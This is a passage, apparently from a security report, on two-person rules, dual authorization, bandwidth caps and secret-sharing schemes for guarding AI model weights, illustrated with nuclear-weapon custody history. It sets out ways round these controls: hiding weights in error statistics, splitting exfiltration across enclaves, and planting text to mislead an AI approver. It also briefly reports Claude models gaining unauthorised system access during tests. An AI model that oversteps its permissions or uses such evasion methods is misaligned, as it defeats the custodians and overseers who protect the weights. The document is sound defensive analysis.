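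Some Air Force rules allowed the person destroying material in tactical, mobile or emergency conditions to waive the witness's clearance and limit the witness to examining the front cover. Such a witness could confirm that a document with the right cover went into the shredder, but not that all its pages did.

Hospitals offer better evidence, because many require a second nurse to check certain medicines and researchers can observe the checks. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. For 92.5% of these, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as a calculated dose. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check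 or none.

Where policy required the check, double-checking had no significant association with errors. Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the other doses, and the odds of an error on those were 29% lower than on the doses they didn't double-check. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they were unsure, and so got a colleague's real attention. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works. It also concerned honest mistakes, whereas a thief would try to mislead his partner. It does show that a second person on a busy ward seldom checks a dose independently, even when the rules require it.

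This has also happened with nuclear weapons. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All twelve should have been unarmed, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next day, where a ground crew discovered the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody had known where they were. Several teams had handled the missiles, and before take-off a member of the aircrew had checked only those under one wing, which were unarmed.

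The crews at Minot believed they were moving harmless weapons, so they weren't following the procedures for nuclear ones, and no single person had to evade the two-person rule. Rules for handling a dangerous object depend on someone first identifying it correctly, and at Minot one team after another relied on the team before it to have done that.

After Edward Snowden, a contractor with a systems administrator's access, copied and leaked a large number of NSA files in 2013, the agency introduced two-person access controls for its data centres and machine rooms, among other measures. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that staff were not consistently locking the server racks and other sensitive equipment inside those rooms. He also found that the agency had not effectively carried out three of the seven measures he examined, including reducing the number of people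 with privileged access.

Both findings apply to the two-person rule. Requiring two people at the door of a machine room gives little protection if one of them can then open any rack while the other isn't watching. Each additional person with privileged access also raises the chance that at least one is corrupt. If 1 in 1,000 people is corrupt, that chance is about 2% for 20 people and 18% for 200.

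Two-person integrity also depends on partners being willing to report what they notice. According to the commission, in virtually every recent espionage case a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have led to detection if he had recognised and reported it. Only about 4% of cleared defence contractors had reported adverse information about an employee. Supervisors were reluctant to harm a subordinate's reputation, and employers feared lawsuits. A partner on the same shift has the same reasons to keep quiet, and would also have to go on working with the person he reported.

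### Whether more guards mean more security

Adding more people to a two-person rule may not improve security. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Redundancy in engineering means having spare components, so an aircraft with two engines can keep flying if one stops. Sagan argued that guards behave less predictably than engines, for three reasons.

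An extra component can cause a failure that takes out all the others. Each engine added to an aircraft makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each added guard might be working for the attackers. People who know that others are on duty also put in less effort because they expect somebody else to notice a problem, which Sagan called social shirking. Psychologists have documented the same effect among bystanders at emergencies. Finally, an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks or relax its other precautions, which he called overcompensation.

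Bunn's reply accepted that guards affect each other's performance but disputed how strong the effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each is 0% effective. Bunn substituted other assumptions and plotted the results. This table gives the combined effectiveness of small numbers of guards, calculated as the chance that at least one succeeds when each acts independently. The formula agrees with the values Bunn gives in his text.

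| Effect of each extra guard on the individual guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan: falls by 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 0% |
| Bunn: multiplied by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Bunn: multiplied by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Bunn: starts at 10%, multiplied by 1.2 | 10% | 23% | 37% | 53% | 82% |

The last row reflects Bunn's point that a lone guard at a large site may be nearly useless and that guards who feel outgunned may run away. He had no data to show which row is right and said that none was public. He proposed gathering data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage, in which both sides carry laser weapons, but conceded that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

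Even on Sagan's own assumptions, a second guard raises effectiveness from 75% to 84%, and a third adds nothing. His argument is therefore weaker against a two-person rule than against larger groups. Bunn also noted that a larger staff may be what makes a two-person rule possible, since a small team may not have enough people to pair up at every critical task. But both were discussing outside attackers, so their percentages can't simply be transferred to a custodian watching a colleague.

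Other replies questioned whether redundancy was the right idea at all. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered it of little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by analyzing the risks. One of his doubts was that a single guard can't necessarily perform the whole function, so an added guard isn't a spare the way an extra engine is. That objection has some force against Sagan's analogy, but it also helps explain the two-person rule. Neither person at a safe can open it alone, and each has the separate job of watching the other, so the second isn't a spare for the first.

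*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. An earlier version of the paper modelled managers who see a security gap and hire guards to close it without increasing their capacity to supervise them. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching the desired level. As the force outgrew its supervision, attackers could more easily place their own people in it, and managers responded to the new gap by hiring again. Shirking worsened the process but did not reverse the gains by itself. Overcompensation did no direct damage, but it left the system closer to the point at which an infiltrator could trigger a decline.

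The result follows from the assumption that supervision doesn't grow with the staff, not from measurements of real guard forces, but managers should worry about that assumption. Moving from one custodian per shift to two nearly doubles the number of people to vet, train and watch, and an organisation that does this without adding to its overworked vetting staff has probably raised *p*. If *p* doubles, adding a partner who misses half of what happens no longer reduces the risk.

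### When the second person is worth having

The second custodian has to be someone the first didn't choose. If two colleagues can arrange their own shifts, a corrupt one can arrange to work with a friend, a subordinate or someone in debt. A manager outside the team should assign the pairs and change them at short notice, which also makes it harder for kidnappers or a foreign intelligence service to know whom to target. Keeping a separate list of holders for each of two locks permanently rules out some pairs, provided that somebody changes a lock's combination whenever a person leaves its list.

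The witness also needs his own information, which he gets if he reads the serial number aloud from the safe while his partner reads it from the register. If he only hears "2333, edition BC, all correct?" and says yes, he has checked very little. The Air Force's requirement that both people can detect a wrong step is the right standard, but an inspector can't tell from two signatures whether it was met. She can test it by arranging for one partner to make a deliberate mistake and seeing whether the other stops him. Repeating these tests regularly would also produce an estimate of *m*, the number in the formula that most managers are likely to guess too low.

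The third condition is that he can refuse, and can report his partner to someone other than their common boss. A junior operator paired with the officer who writes his performance review would find it hard to report that the officer had photographed a key list. He counts as honest in the formula, but he provides little more protection than a partner who looked away.

Physical barriers matter because people get tired of watching. Two locks make the second person necessary even when attention lapses, whereas a no-lone zone depends on both people staying in the room and awake. But the locks only control opening the safe. Once it is open, protection depends entirely on attention, so the period that requires it should be short. A person can watch someone else's hands for the minutes it takes to load a key tape into a cipher machine, but few people can do so for an eight-hour shift.

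Where these conditions hold, a second person is probably worth the cost for a few brief, critical tasks. If the partner would join in a theft 5% of the time and, when honest, would miss one theft in ten, the formula gives about a sevenfold reduction in risk. If the partner would join in half the time and, when honest, would miss half of thefts, the risk falls by only a quarter, and the organisation would do better to spend the money on vetting or on having fewer keys to guard.

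## Two-person rules for model weights inside AI companies

Two custodians opening a safe have to stand there together, but engineers at an AI company reach model weights over a network, often from different buildings. The second person therefore usually takes part by approving a request on a screen. This is dual authorization, a technical rule that a command runs only after two authorised people approve it, though neither has to watch it run.

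### From request to temporary access

Suppose release R7, the invented model from the ledger of encrypted copies, gives wrong answers on one cluster of servers. Haddad, an engineer, needs to read the weights to find the fault, but has no permanent permission to do so. A typical system handles it like this:

1. Haddad files a request that names the file, the operation, the cluster, the reason and the time she needs, say four hours.
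2. The system checks that her role allows her to ask and sends the request to a list of approvers. It won't accept her own approval.
3. Novak, who is on the list, reads the request, proves his identity with a physical security key and approves it.
4. The system gives Haddad a temporary credential that works only for that file, on that cluster, for four hours.
5. The storage system records each use of the credential in a log that neither of them can edit.

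Much of the benefit comes from the time limit. If 30 engineers each need four hours of access a month, someone has access for at most 120 of the month's roughly 730 hours, or about a sixth of the time. With permanent permissions, all 30 would have access all the time, and an intruder who took over any of their laptops could read the weights immediately.

Changes to the approval system also need two people, because anyone who can edit the list of approvers can add an accomplice, and anyone who can change the software can remove the check. The rule is harder to apply in emergencies. In its widely used catalogue of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public safety requires an immediate response. A company can keep a second approver on call at night, or it can let one engineer bypass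 the rule and set off an alarm. The bypass is cheaper, but a thief could exploit it by waiting for an emergency or causing one.

### What an approver cannot see

Novak can check that R7 has a fault, that Haddad works on it and that four hours is a reasonable time, but he can't see what she does next. If she spends ten minutes on the fault and the rest of the session copying weights to another disk, the log may show only that an authorised engineer read an authorised file. The Air Force required the second person to be able to detect a wrong step, which Novak can't do without seeing her work.

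In the formula for two custodians, *m* was the chance that an honest partner misses the theft. If the partner only approves requests and the thief has a legitimate reason to open the file, *m* is close to 1, and the risk is almost the same as with no partner. That chance is much lower if the thief has to request something unusual, such as sending the weights to a laptop. Dual authorization therefore forces a corrupt engineer to wait for a plausible reason or invent one, and it leaves a record of both names. This is useful, but it provides far less protection than a witness does.

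An approval rule also checks for two accounts rather than two people who are present. An intruder who controls both Haddad's and Novak's laptops can file a request from one and approve it from the other, even if both employees are honest. Physical security keys make this harder because somebody has to touch them. Even so, malicious software on Novak's laptop could show him a harmless request while he approves a different one.

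An attacker can bypass a two-person rule by exploiting a vulnerability in the software that runs a model, then reading the weights from a server that already has permission to load them. RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur had less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in that software, while the most capable states had more than an 80% chance.

### The SL5 draft's rules for people and code

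Version 0.1 of the draft standard for SL5, RAND's top security level, dated March 2026, has separate controls for approval, presence and running code. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST's catalogue. It covers only measures that companies would have to start preparing years ahead to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

Under control AC-3(2), each company decides which commands need two approvers, with emphasis on those involving the protected models or their keys. At least one approver for any operation on weights must be a custodian from the highest of five staff tiers (SenL-1 to SenL-5). The company would interview candidates for the top two tiers and their referees, and would rescreen custodians every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for the lowest tier. The draft's reason is that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a sophisticated adversary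 warrants. If a company can't do much to reduce *p*, the chance that a custodian is corrupt, it has to rely more on the second person.

Companies may enforce the two-person rule with approval software or with split knowledge, which divides a key into parts so that someone holding one part learns nothing about the whole key. Approval software counts the approvals and then uses a credential it already holds, so whoever controls the software can use that credential without the approvals. With split knowledge, the full key doesn't exist until both people combine their parts. After that, the company still has to prevent either person from copying it.

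**Presence.** The second control, PE-2(3), covers "Red Zones", hardened rooms that contain all the equipment on the protected network and every place from which staff can reach it. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only SenL-5 custodians may enter unescorted. A custodian must continuously escort anyone else, including people one tier down, and the company logs what the escorted person does.

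The draft calls this rule two-person integrity, but as written the rule is closer to the Air Force's no-lone zone, because the two people needn't work on the same task. It would also be expensive. The protected network includes the offices where researchers work, so a company with 300 researchers on it would have to escort nearly all of them or promote many to the top tier. Promoting them would undo much of the benefit of having few custodians.

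Unlike someone loading a key tape, an engineer at a terminal may type hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and a colleague watching would struggle to tell which ones copied something. Control CM-7(5) addresses this by banning interactive coding in the weight enclaves. Only software on an approved list runs there, and the company must test and sign each program first.

Under this rule, Haddad would have to write a diagnostic program, submit it for testing and wait for its results, instead of logging in to look around. Reviewers could then examine the whole task before it ran, which Novak couldn't do. A program can still hide a theft, for example by encoding a few weights in the last digits of its error statistics, so reviewers have to look for more than obvious copying. The rule would also slow Haddad down, since every new idea about the fault could mean another round of testing. For that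 reason, the draft puts most experiments, including those that AI models write and run, outside the enclaves, where it allows code that hasn't had full human review.

### A hardware cap on outgoing data

Two corrupt custodians can approve each other's requests, escort each other and perhaps sign each other's code. A cap on outgoing data still limits them because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty during the theft. Control SC-7(10) in the draft sets a physical bandwidth limit around each weight enclave. This works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers.

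The table shows how long it takes to send a one-terabyte model, a copy rounded to half that size, and a 32-byte weight key. The last column assumes four bytes of text per token.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full copy (1 TB) | Rounded copy (500 GB) | Weight key (32 bytes) | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 0.03 milliseconds | 250,000 tokens per second |
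| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 58 days | 0.3 milliseconds | 25,000 tokens per second |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 3 milliseconds | 2,500 tokens per second |

At 50 tokens per second for each user, the loosest cap allows 5,000 simultaneous users and the tightest allows 50. A company with millions of customers couldn't run its public service under either cap. The tightest might suit an internal research model at a company close to automating its own AI research, which is the case the draft is mainly about. To save capacity, the company could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarise results inside the enclave before sending them.

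These times assume that the thief has the whole link and nobody notices. A thief who wants to hide among ordinary answers can use only a small share of it. With 1% of a link capped at 1 MB per second, the full copy takes 3.2 years, by which time newer models would probably have made it much less valuable. But if ten enclaves hold the same model, each capped at 10 kB per second, accomplices who take a tenth of the file from each need only 116 days. A company that sets its cap one enclave at a time would therefore overestimate its protection. The draft leaves the thresholds to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker.

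An administrator can also raise a cap set in software, and a technician who can replace a hardware device can replace the cap it enforces. The draft also bans network links between enclaves and requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the cap, so a legitimate drive can carry a whole model out of the building in an afternoon. The Air Force's rules for sealed key tapes fit these transfers well.

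No practical bandwidth cap can protect the key that decrypts the weights, because the key is so small. A thief would also need an encrypted copy of the weights, but companies keep backups, and a backup vault may have a fast connection. One person could copy the encrypted file from the vault while another took the key from the enclave, without either sending a terabyte through the slow link. Limiting bandwidth is worthwhile only if the company also keeps the key out of people's hands or guards the encrypted files almost as carefully as the readable ones.

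RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for facilities that only run finished models. These purpose-built SL5 sites would have strict internal partitions and data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. A diode on the line that brings in questions, for instance, would stop a thief from sending anything back along it. RAND judged that companies could build such sites with proven technology, but the sites' fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

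### An AI agent as the second approver

NIST's text for dual authorization uses the phrase "two authorized individuals", which in ordinary usage means people, and the SL5 draft keeps that wording. If inattention is the main weakness of dual authorization, though, using an AI agent as an approver is appealing. An agent could read every line of a diagnostic program and every log entry at three in the morning, when a human approver would probably click "approve".

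The draft also gives two reasons for caution, though neither concerns approvers directly. It warns that outsiders may plant text in code to mislead a language model reviewing it, and it calls the available defences insufficient. A corrupt engineer could plant such text in a request. A model may also be an insider threat itself, but the draft leaves specific measures against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, to later versions.

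There is some evidence that models overstep their permissions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. The models weren't approving anything, so the incidents don't show how a model would behave as a custodian, but they make it hard to assume that one would stay within its assigned role.

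An AI approver's independence is also doubtful. Whoever can edit its instructions controls its decisions, and if the same model reviews every request, a trick that works on it once will work every time. It might also be reviewing requests for its own weights. A company could sensibly let an agent block a request or alert a human, while still requiring two people to approve. The agent would then add some scrutiny without being able to release anything. The drawback is false alarms, and staff who get too many will find ways around them.

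### What companies have disclosed

In May 2024, RAND found that companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures for protecting weights, such as cutting the number of people with access, although all were feasible within a year.

A year later, Anthropic listed two-party authorization systems among the security enhancements for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is on the company's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. The list also included controls on outgoing bandwidth and on software on staff computers, and procedures for approving changes. Anthropic said the measures protected weights against attackers other than states, and that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

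Anthropic's policy at the time also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 had to withstand. The policy's definition of the term included anyone who had persistent access to systems that process weights, or who could request time-limited access to them, so it would cover Haddad. The company had therefore adopted a two-person control without promising that its security would stop the people subject to that control. Readers of the policy disagreed about whether it treated a data centre operator's staff as insiders or as outside suppliers with their own safeguards. The distinction matters when a cloud host has the machines.

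Google DeepMind's researchers have described limiting unilateral access to weights only as an aim, not as a control already in place. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The SL5 draft says that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Their contributions also aren't evidence that either company follows it.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, addressing 31 types of attack that RAND considered highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from the NIST catalogue that includes dual authorization, and designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. RAND's 2024 version of SL3 had already called for several people to authorise sensitive operations.

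Outside evidence suggests that the largest companies were still short of that level at the end of 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen thought stronger protection would require limiting employees' access, among other changes, and could slow model development.

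The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. This admission is more credible than a list of controls because it goes against the company's own interest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the disclosures, but on the presumption that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

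The same risk report covered a breach that a two-person rule for weights would not have prevented. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's interface and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, so custody held in the narrow sense, but the contractors did not need the weights to use the model.

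An overall grade such as "just below SL3" doesn't show whether any particular control works. The SL5 draft wouldn't settle that either, because it lets a company's own chief security officer certify the company's protected rooms. The draft lists whether such self-certification is meaningful as an open question. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. With that access, evaluators could test dual authorization by filing requests with false but plausible reasons and counting how many the approvers reject.

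## Dividing a key between organisations

Two approvers from the same AI company can't stop the company from copying the weights, so at least one approval has to come from another organisation. From 1958 the British and American governments tried this with ballistic missiles, and each held a key.

### Thor missiles in Britain

The United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor nuclear missiles. Under an agreement of February 1958, any launch had to be a joint decision of the two governments (Twigge and Scott, *The Other Other Missiles of October*, 2000). Britain owned and manned the missiles, apart from a small American force that had custody of the warheads, as a minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1983). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment with the first squadron also maintained the warheads, received US orders to release them and trained the Royal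 Air Force crews.

Launch orders reached each squadron through separate British and American channels. An RAF officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Acting alone, a British crew could therefore launch only an unarmed missile, and the American officer could arm a warhead but not launch it.

Planners at first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles. Getting a Thor ready would then have taken 57 hours with the warheads at Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours with them at the squadrons' main bases. With the warhead already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the decision in May 1960 was to fit the warheads. The United States lost much of its physical control as a result. A memorandum to Secretary of State Christian Herter pointed out that the only real American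 control was now possession of one firing key, and that the ally, which had the other, could equally claim exclusive custody.

The key system also had faults. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that devising ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses. Twigge and Scott thought it perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis, but virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch.

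The keys also did not control any step before the launch. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the head of RAF Bomber Command raised the alert, and his staff brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness. They apparently did this without consulting the Americans, although American officers in Britain would have known.

A developer that sends encrypted weights to a customer and keeps the key is in a position similar to the Americans'. Its veto depends entirely on the lock, and the customer controls the building and the machine and can spend as long as it wants looking for a way around it.

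### Coded locks on weapons in allied hands

In April 1962 an American government party inspected nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. One member's report, the National Security Archive's *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), describes Jupiter launch sites, each with three missiles ready and warheads attached. Allied guards controlled the gate and patrolled the site. Normally one American air policeman watched the warheads, and he could use his pistol only to protect himself. An American officer in the launch van wore the three keys needed to fuel the missiles and finish preparing them for firing.

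The Americans could not reach their warheads unless allied operators lowered the missiles. The observer called American custody of the warheads "essentially symbolic" and concluded that allied forces could easily take them. Americans controlled access to the separate storage bunkers, but those rarely held any Jupiter warheads.

The Defense Department was considering a combination lock to replace the American officer's launch key. The observer doubted that it would stop a determined crew, who could get the officer out of the way and reach the electrical circuit behind the lock. A better place for the lock was inside the weapon. Congress's atomic energy committee had been interested in such devices since 1960, according to a hearing transcript at the National Security Archive, and had recommended electronic ones to the president after inspecting NATO sites itself.

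In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive links, for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units. In an attached memorandum, his adviser Jerome Wiesner explained that warheads for the longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get a lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Any level of command could hold the number, even the American officer at the site, though he would then be as exposed as he had been with a key.

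Wiesner listed the aims such a lock might serve, from stopping one deranged individual to making a weapon useless to a foreign power that seized it. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against an individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis. Fully protecting a seized weapon would need further development, so that the weapon destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

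The United States now keeps more than a key to its nuclear bombs in Europe. NATO describes American control and custody of them as "absolute", and allies supply the aircraft to carry them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the bombs are stored in underground vaults, off the aircraft, and that the United States keeps the arming codes. The Aviationist's *Discussions Ongoing to Expand US Nuclear Presence Europe* (2026) lists six host countries and reports that Washington is open to adding more.

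| Arrangement | What the ally held | What the United States held |
|---|---|---|
| Thor in Britain, from 1960 | Missile with warhead attached, launch key | Arming key, one officer at the launch |
| Jupiter sites, 1962 | Gate, guards, equipment for lowering the missile | Launch keys, usually one custodian watching the warheads |
| Bombs in Europe today | Bases and some of the aircraft | Bombs in vaults, arming codes |

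Encryption is a stronger lock than any of these because a thief who steals an encrypted file gets only scrambled numbers without the key, whereas a soldier who gets behind a key switch finds a working circuit. An organisation can also divide the file's key among several parties, which is hard to do safely with a metal key.

### Splitting a key with a random pad

Split knowledge requires that someone holding one part of a key learn nothing about the whole key. Cutting a key in half does not meet this requirement, because each holder then knows half of the bits. An older encryption standard used 56-bit keys, and someone with 28 of the bits would have to try only 2²⁸ possibilities for the rest, about 268 million, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

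A random pad achieves this with an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose the developer and the cloud host want to split a key of four bits, 1011:

1. A trusted device generates a random pad of the same length, say 0110, and gives it to the developer.
2. The device computes 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101 and gives the result to the host.
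3. To recover the key, the two parties combine their shares: 1101 XOR 0110 = 1011.

The developer's share is a random number chosen without reference to the key, so it reveals nothing about the key. The host's share also reveals nothing, however much computing power the host has. Given that share, each of the 16 possible keys matches exactly one pad, and the device was equally likely to choose any of the 16 pads. For example, if the key were 0000, the pad would have been 1101, and if the key were 1111, the pad would have been 0010. The same holds for a 256-bit key, with 2²⁵⁶ possible pads.

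The device must use each pad only once. If it splits two keys with the same pad, the host can XOR its two shares to cancel the pad and learn exactly where the keys differ. The device also holds the whole key while it makes the shares, so the parties have to trust it to erase the key afterwards.

The method extends to any number of parties. With three, the device generates two pads, gives one to each of two parties, and XORs the key with both pads to make the third party's share. Each party then has a veto, but can also make the key unrecoverable by losing its share. A fire that destroyed the customer's share, or the failure of an HSM that nobody had backed up, would make that copy of the weights unreadable. The US government took this risk with two parties in the 1990s, when it split the keys of its Clipper encryption chip between two agencies.

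### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a method for dividing a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can recover it, while any *k* − 1 learn nothing about it. The paper starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when six or more are present. With ordinary padlocks, each group of five needs a different lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

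Shamir's scheme uses geometry instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. To share a secret so that any two of three holders can recover it, a device draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each holder one point on that line.

Suppose the secret is 42. The device picks a random slope, here 17, which gives the line

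*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x*.

It does all its arithmetic modulo 97, a prime number, so it divides every result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The holders' shares are the values at 1, 2 and 3:

- *f*(1) = 42 + 17 = 59
- *f*(2) = 42 + 34 = 76
- *f*(3) = 42 + 51 = 93

All three results happen to be below 97, so the remainders change nothing here. The device then erases the slope and the secret.

If holder 2 is away, holders 1 and 3 can combine their shares. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 the line rises by 93 − 59 = 34, so its slope is 34 ÷ 2 = 17. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0, which is 59 − 17 = 42. Holders 2 and 3 would find the same slope, 93 − 76 = 17, and the same secret, 76 − (2 × 17) = 42.

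Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 59 at *x* = 1. For any secret that she guesses, there is exactly one slope that would have given her this share:

| Guessed secret | Slope it would require | Value at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 |
| 42 | 17 | 59 |
| 59 | 0 | 59 |
| 60 | 96 | 156, remainder 59 |
| 96 | 60 | 156, remainder 59 |

The same is true of the other 92 possible secrets. The device was equally likely to choose any slope from 0 to 96, so the share makes no secret more likely than another. Without remainders, and with the same whole-number slopes from 0 to 96, holder 1 would know that the secret was at most 59, and holder 2, whose share is 76, would know that it was even.

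For a quorum of three, the device adds another random number and uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Each further member of the quorum requires one more random number. To share a 256-bit key, the device uses a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶, and each share is about as long as the key.

### Choosing the quorum

For robustness, Shamir recommended dividing a key into *n* = 2*k* − 1 shares, where any *k* shares can recover it, as in 2 of 3 or 3 of 5. With 2 of 3, the holders can still recover the key after losing one share, and a thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key. He considered the scheme well suited to mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests, and pointed out that giving everyone a veto can paralyse the group.

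If the three holders are the developer, the host and the customer, a 2-of-3 rule lets the host and the customer open the developer's weights without asking it. A 3-of-3 rule prevents this, but losing any one share then loses the key. No threshold avoids both risks, so the parties have to decide whether they fear a coalition or a lost share more. For weights, a lost share is usually the lesser harm, because the developer still has the original and can issue a new encrypted copy.

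A rule that only counts people can also let one organisation act alone. If the developer and the host each appoint three custodians, and any three of the six can release the key, either organisation can release it without the other. The parties can prevent this by using a random pad to split the key into two shares, one for each organisation, and dividing each share among that organisation's three custodians so that any two can reconstruct it. A release then needs two people from each side, and one absence on either side doesn't block it.

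Shamir's scheme can also give some holders more shares than others. In his example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares. An executive has one, a vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. This may be convenient within a company, but between organisations it would let a party with enough shares use the key without the others' agreement.

### Refreshing the shares

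A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. The holders can defeat this by changing the shares without changing the secret. They choose a new random line that passes through zero at *x* = 0, for example 30*x*, and add its value at each holder's *x* to that holder's share. Modulo 97, the shares 59, 76 and 93 become 89, 39 and 86, which lie on the line 42 + 47*x*.

A thief who has the old share 59 and steals the new share 39 will compute a slope of −20 and a secret of 79 instead of 42. Two new shares still give 42, but so do two old ones, so each holder has to erase the old share. The refresh doesn't change the weight key, so it can't help if someone has already seen the whole key.

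### HSM quorums and threshold decryption

In Shamir's cheque-signing example, three executives put magnetic cards into a machine that assembles the signature key, uses it and destroys it. The machine stores no secrets between uses, so nobody has to protect it against inspection. But it holds the whole key while signing, so a tampered machine could keep a copy.

Doing this work inside an HSM reduces that danger. Some HSMs start only after enough people have inserted smart cards, each holding a share of an activation secret. The device may then answer any number of requests until someone switches it off, so the quorum controls when the device is available but does not approve each use. Other HSMs keep the key ready but require a set number of signed approvals for every request. This second design suits model weights better, provided that changing the approval rules requires the same quorum.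 Otherwise, an administrator could reduce the required number of approvals from three to one.

Someone still has to house the HSM. If it belongs to the cloud host, the developer and the customer depend on the host's hardware and on the manufacturer's claims about it. Threshold decryption avoids this because each party keeps its key share in its own device, and no device ever assembles the whole key.

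In a small example, all multiplication is modulo 23. The developer secretly picks 4 and the host secretly picks 3, so their joint private key is 4 + 3 = 7, though neither of them knows it. The developer publishes 5⁴, which is 4, and the host publishes 5³, which is 10. Anyone can multiply these to get the joint public key, 4 × 10 = 40, which is 17 modulo 23.

1. **Encryption.** The developer wants to lock a weight key, here the number 10. It picks a random number, 6, and computes 5⁶, which is 8. It also computes 17⁶, which is 12, and uses this as a mask: 10 × 12 = 120, which leaves 5. It stores the pair (8, 5) and erases the 6.
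2. **Partial decryption.** When both parties approve a release, the developer computes 8⁴, which is 2, and the host computes 8³, which is 6. Each sends only its result.
3. **Combination.** The server multiplies the results, 2 × 6 = 12, and has the mask. Dividing 5 by 12 modulo 23 gives 10, the weight key.

Neither party sent its secret number, and the private key 7 never existed on any machine. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to do the equivalent of working back from 8 and 2 to the exponent 4. This guarantee is weaker than a random pad's, which no amount of computing can break. Combined with Shamir's method, the technique also works for a quorum such as 2 of 3.

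Threshold decryption requires the parties to approve every new release of a weight key. If they assembled the private key on one machine even once, whoever ran that machine could keep it and later unlock every weight key encrypted under it. Instead, the server gets only the weight key that the parties approved, though it can use that key to open that copy of the weights for as long as the file exists.

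### Signing the internet's root key

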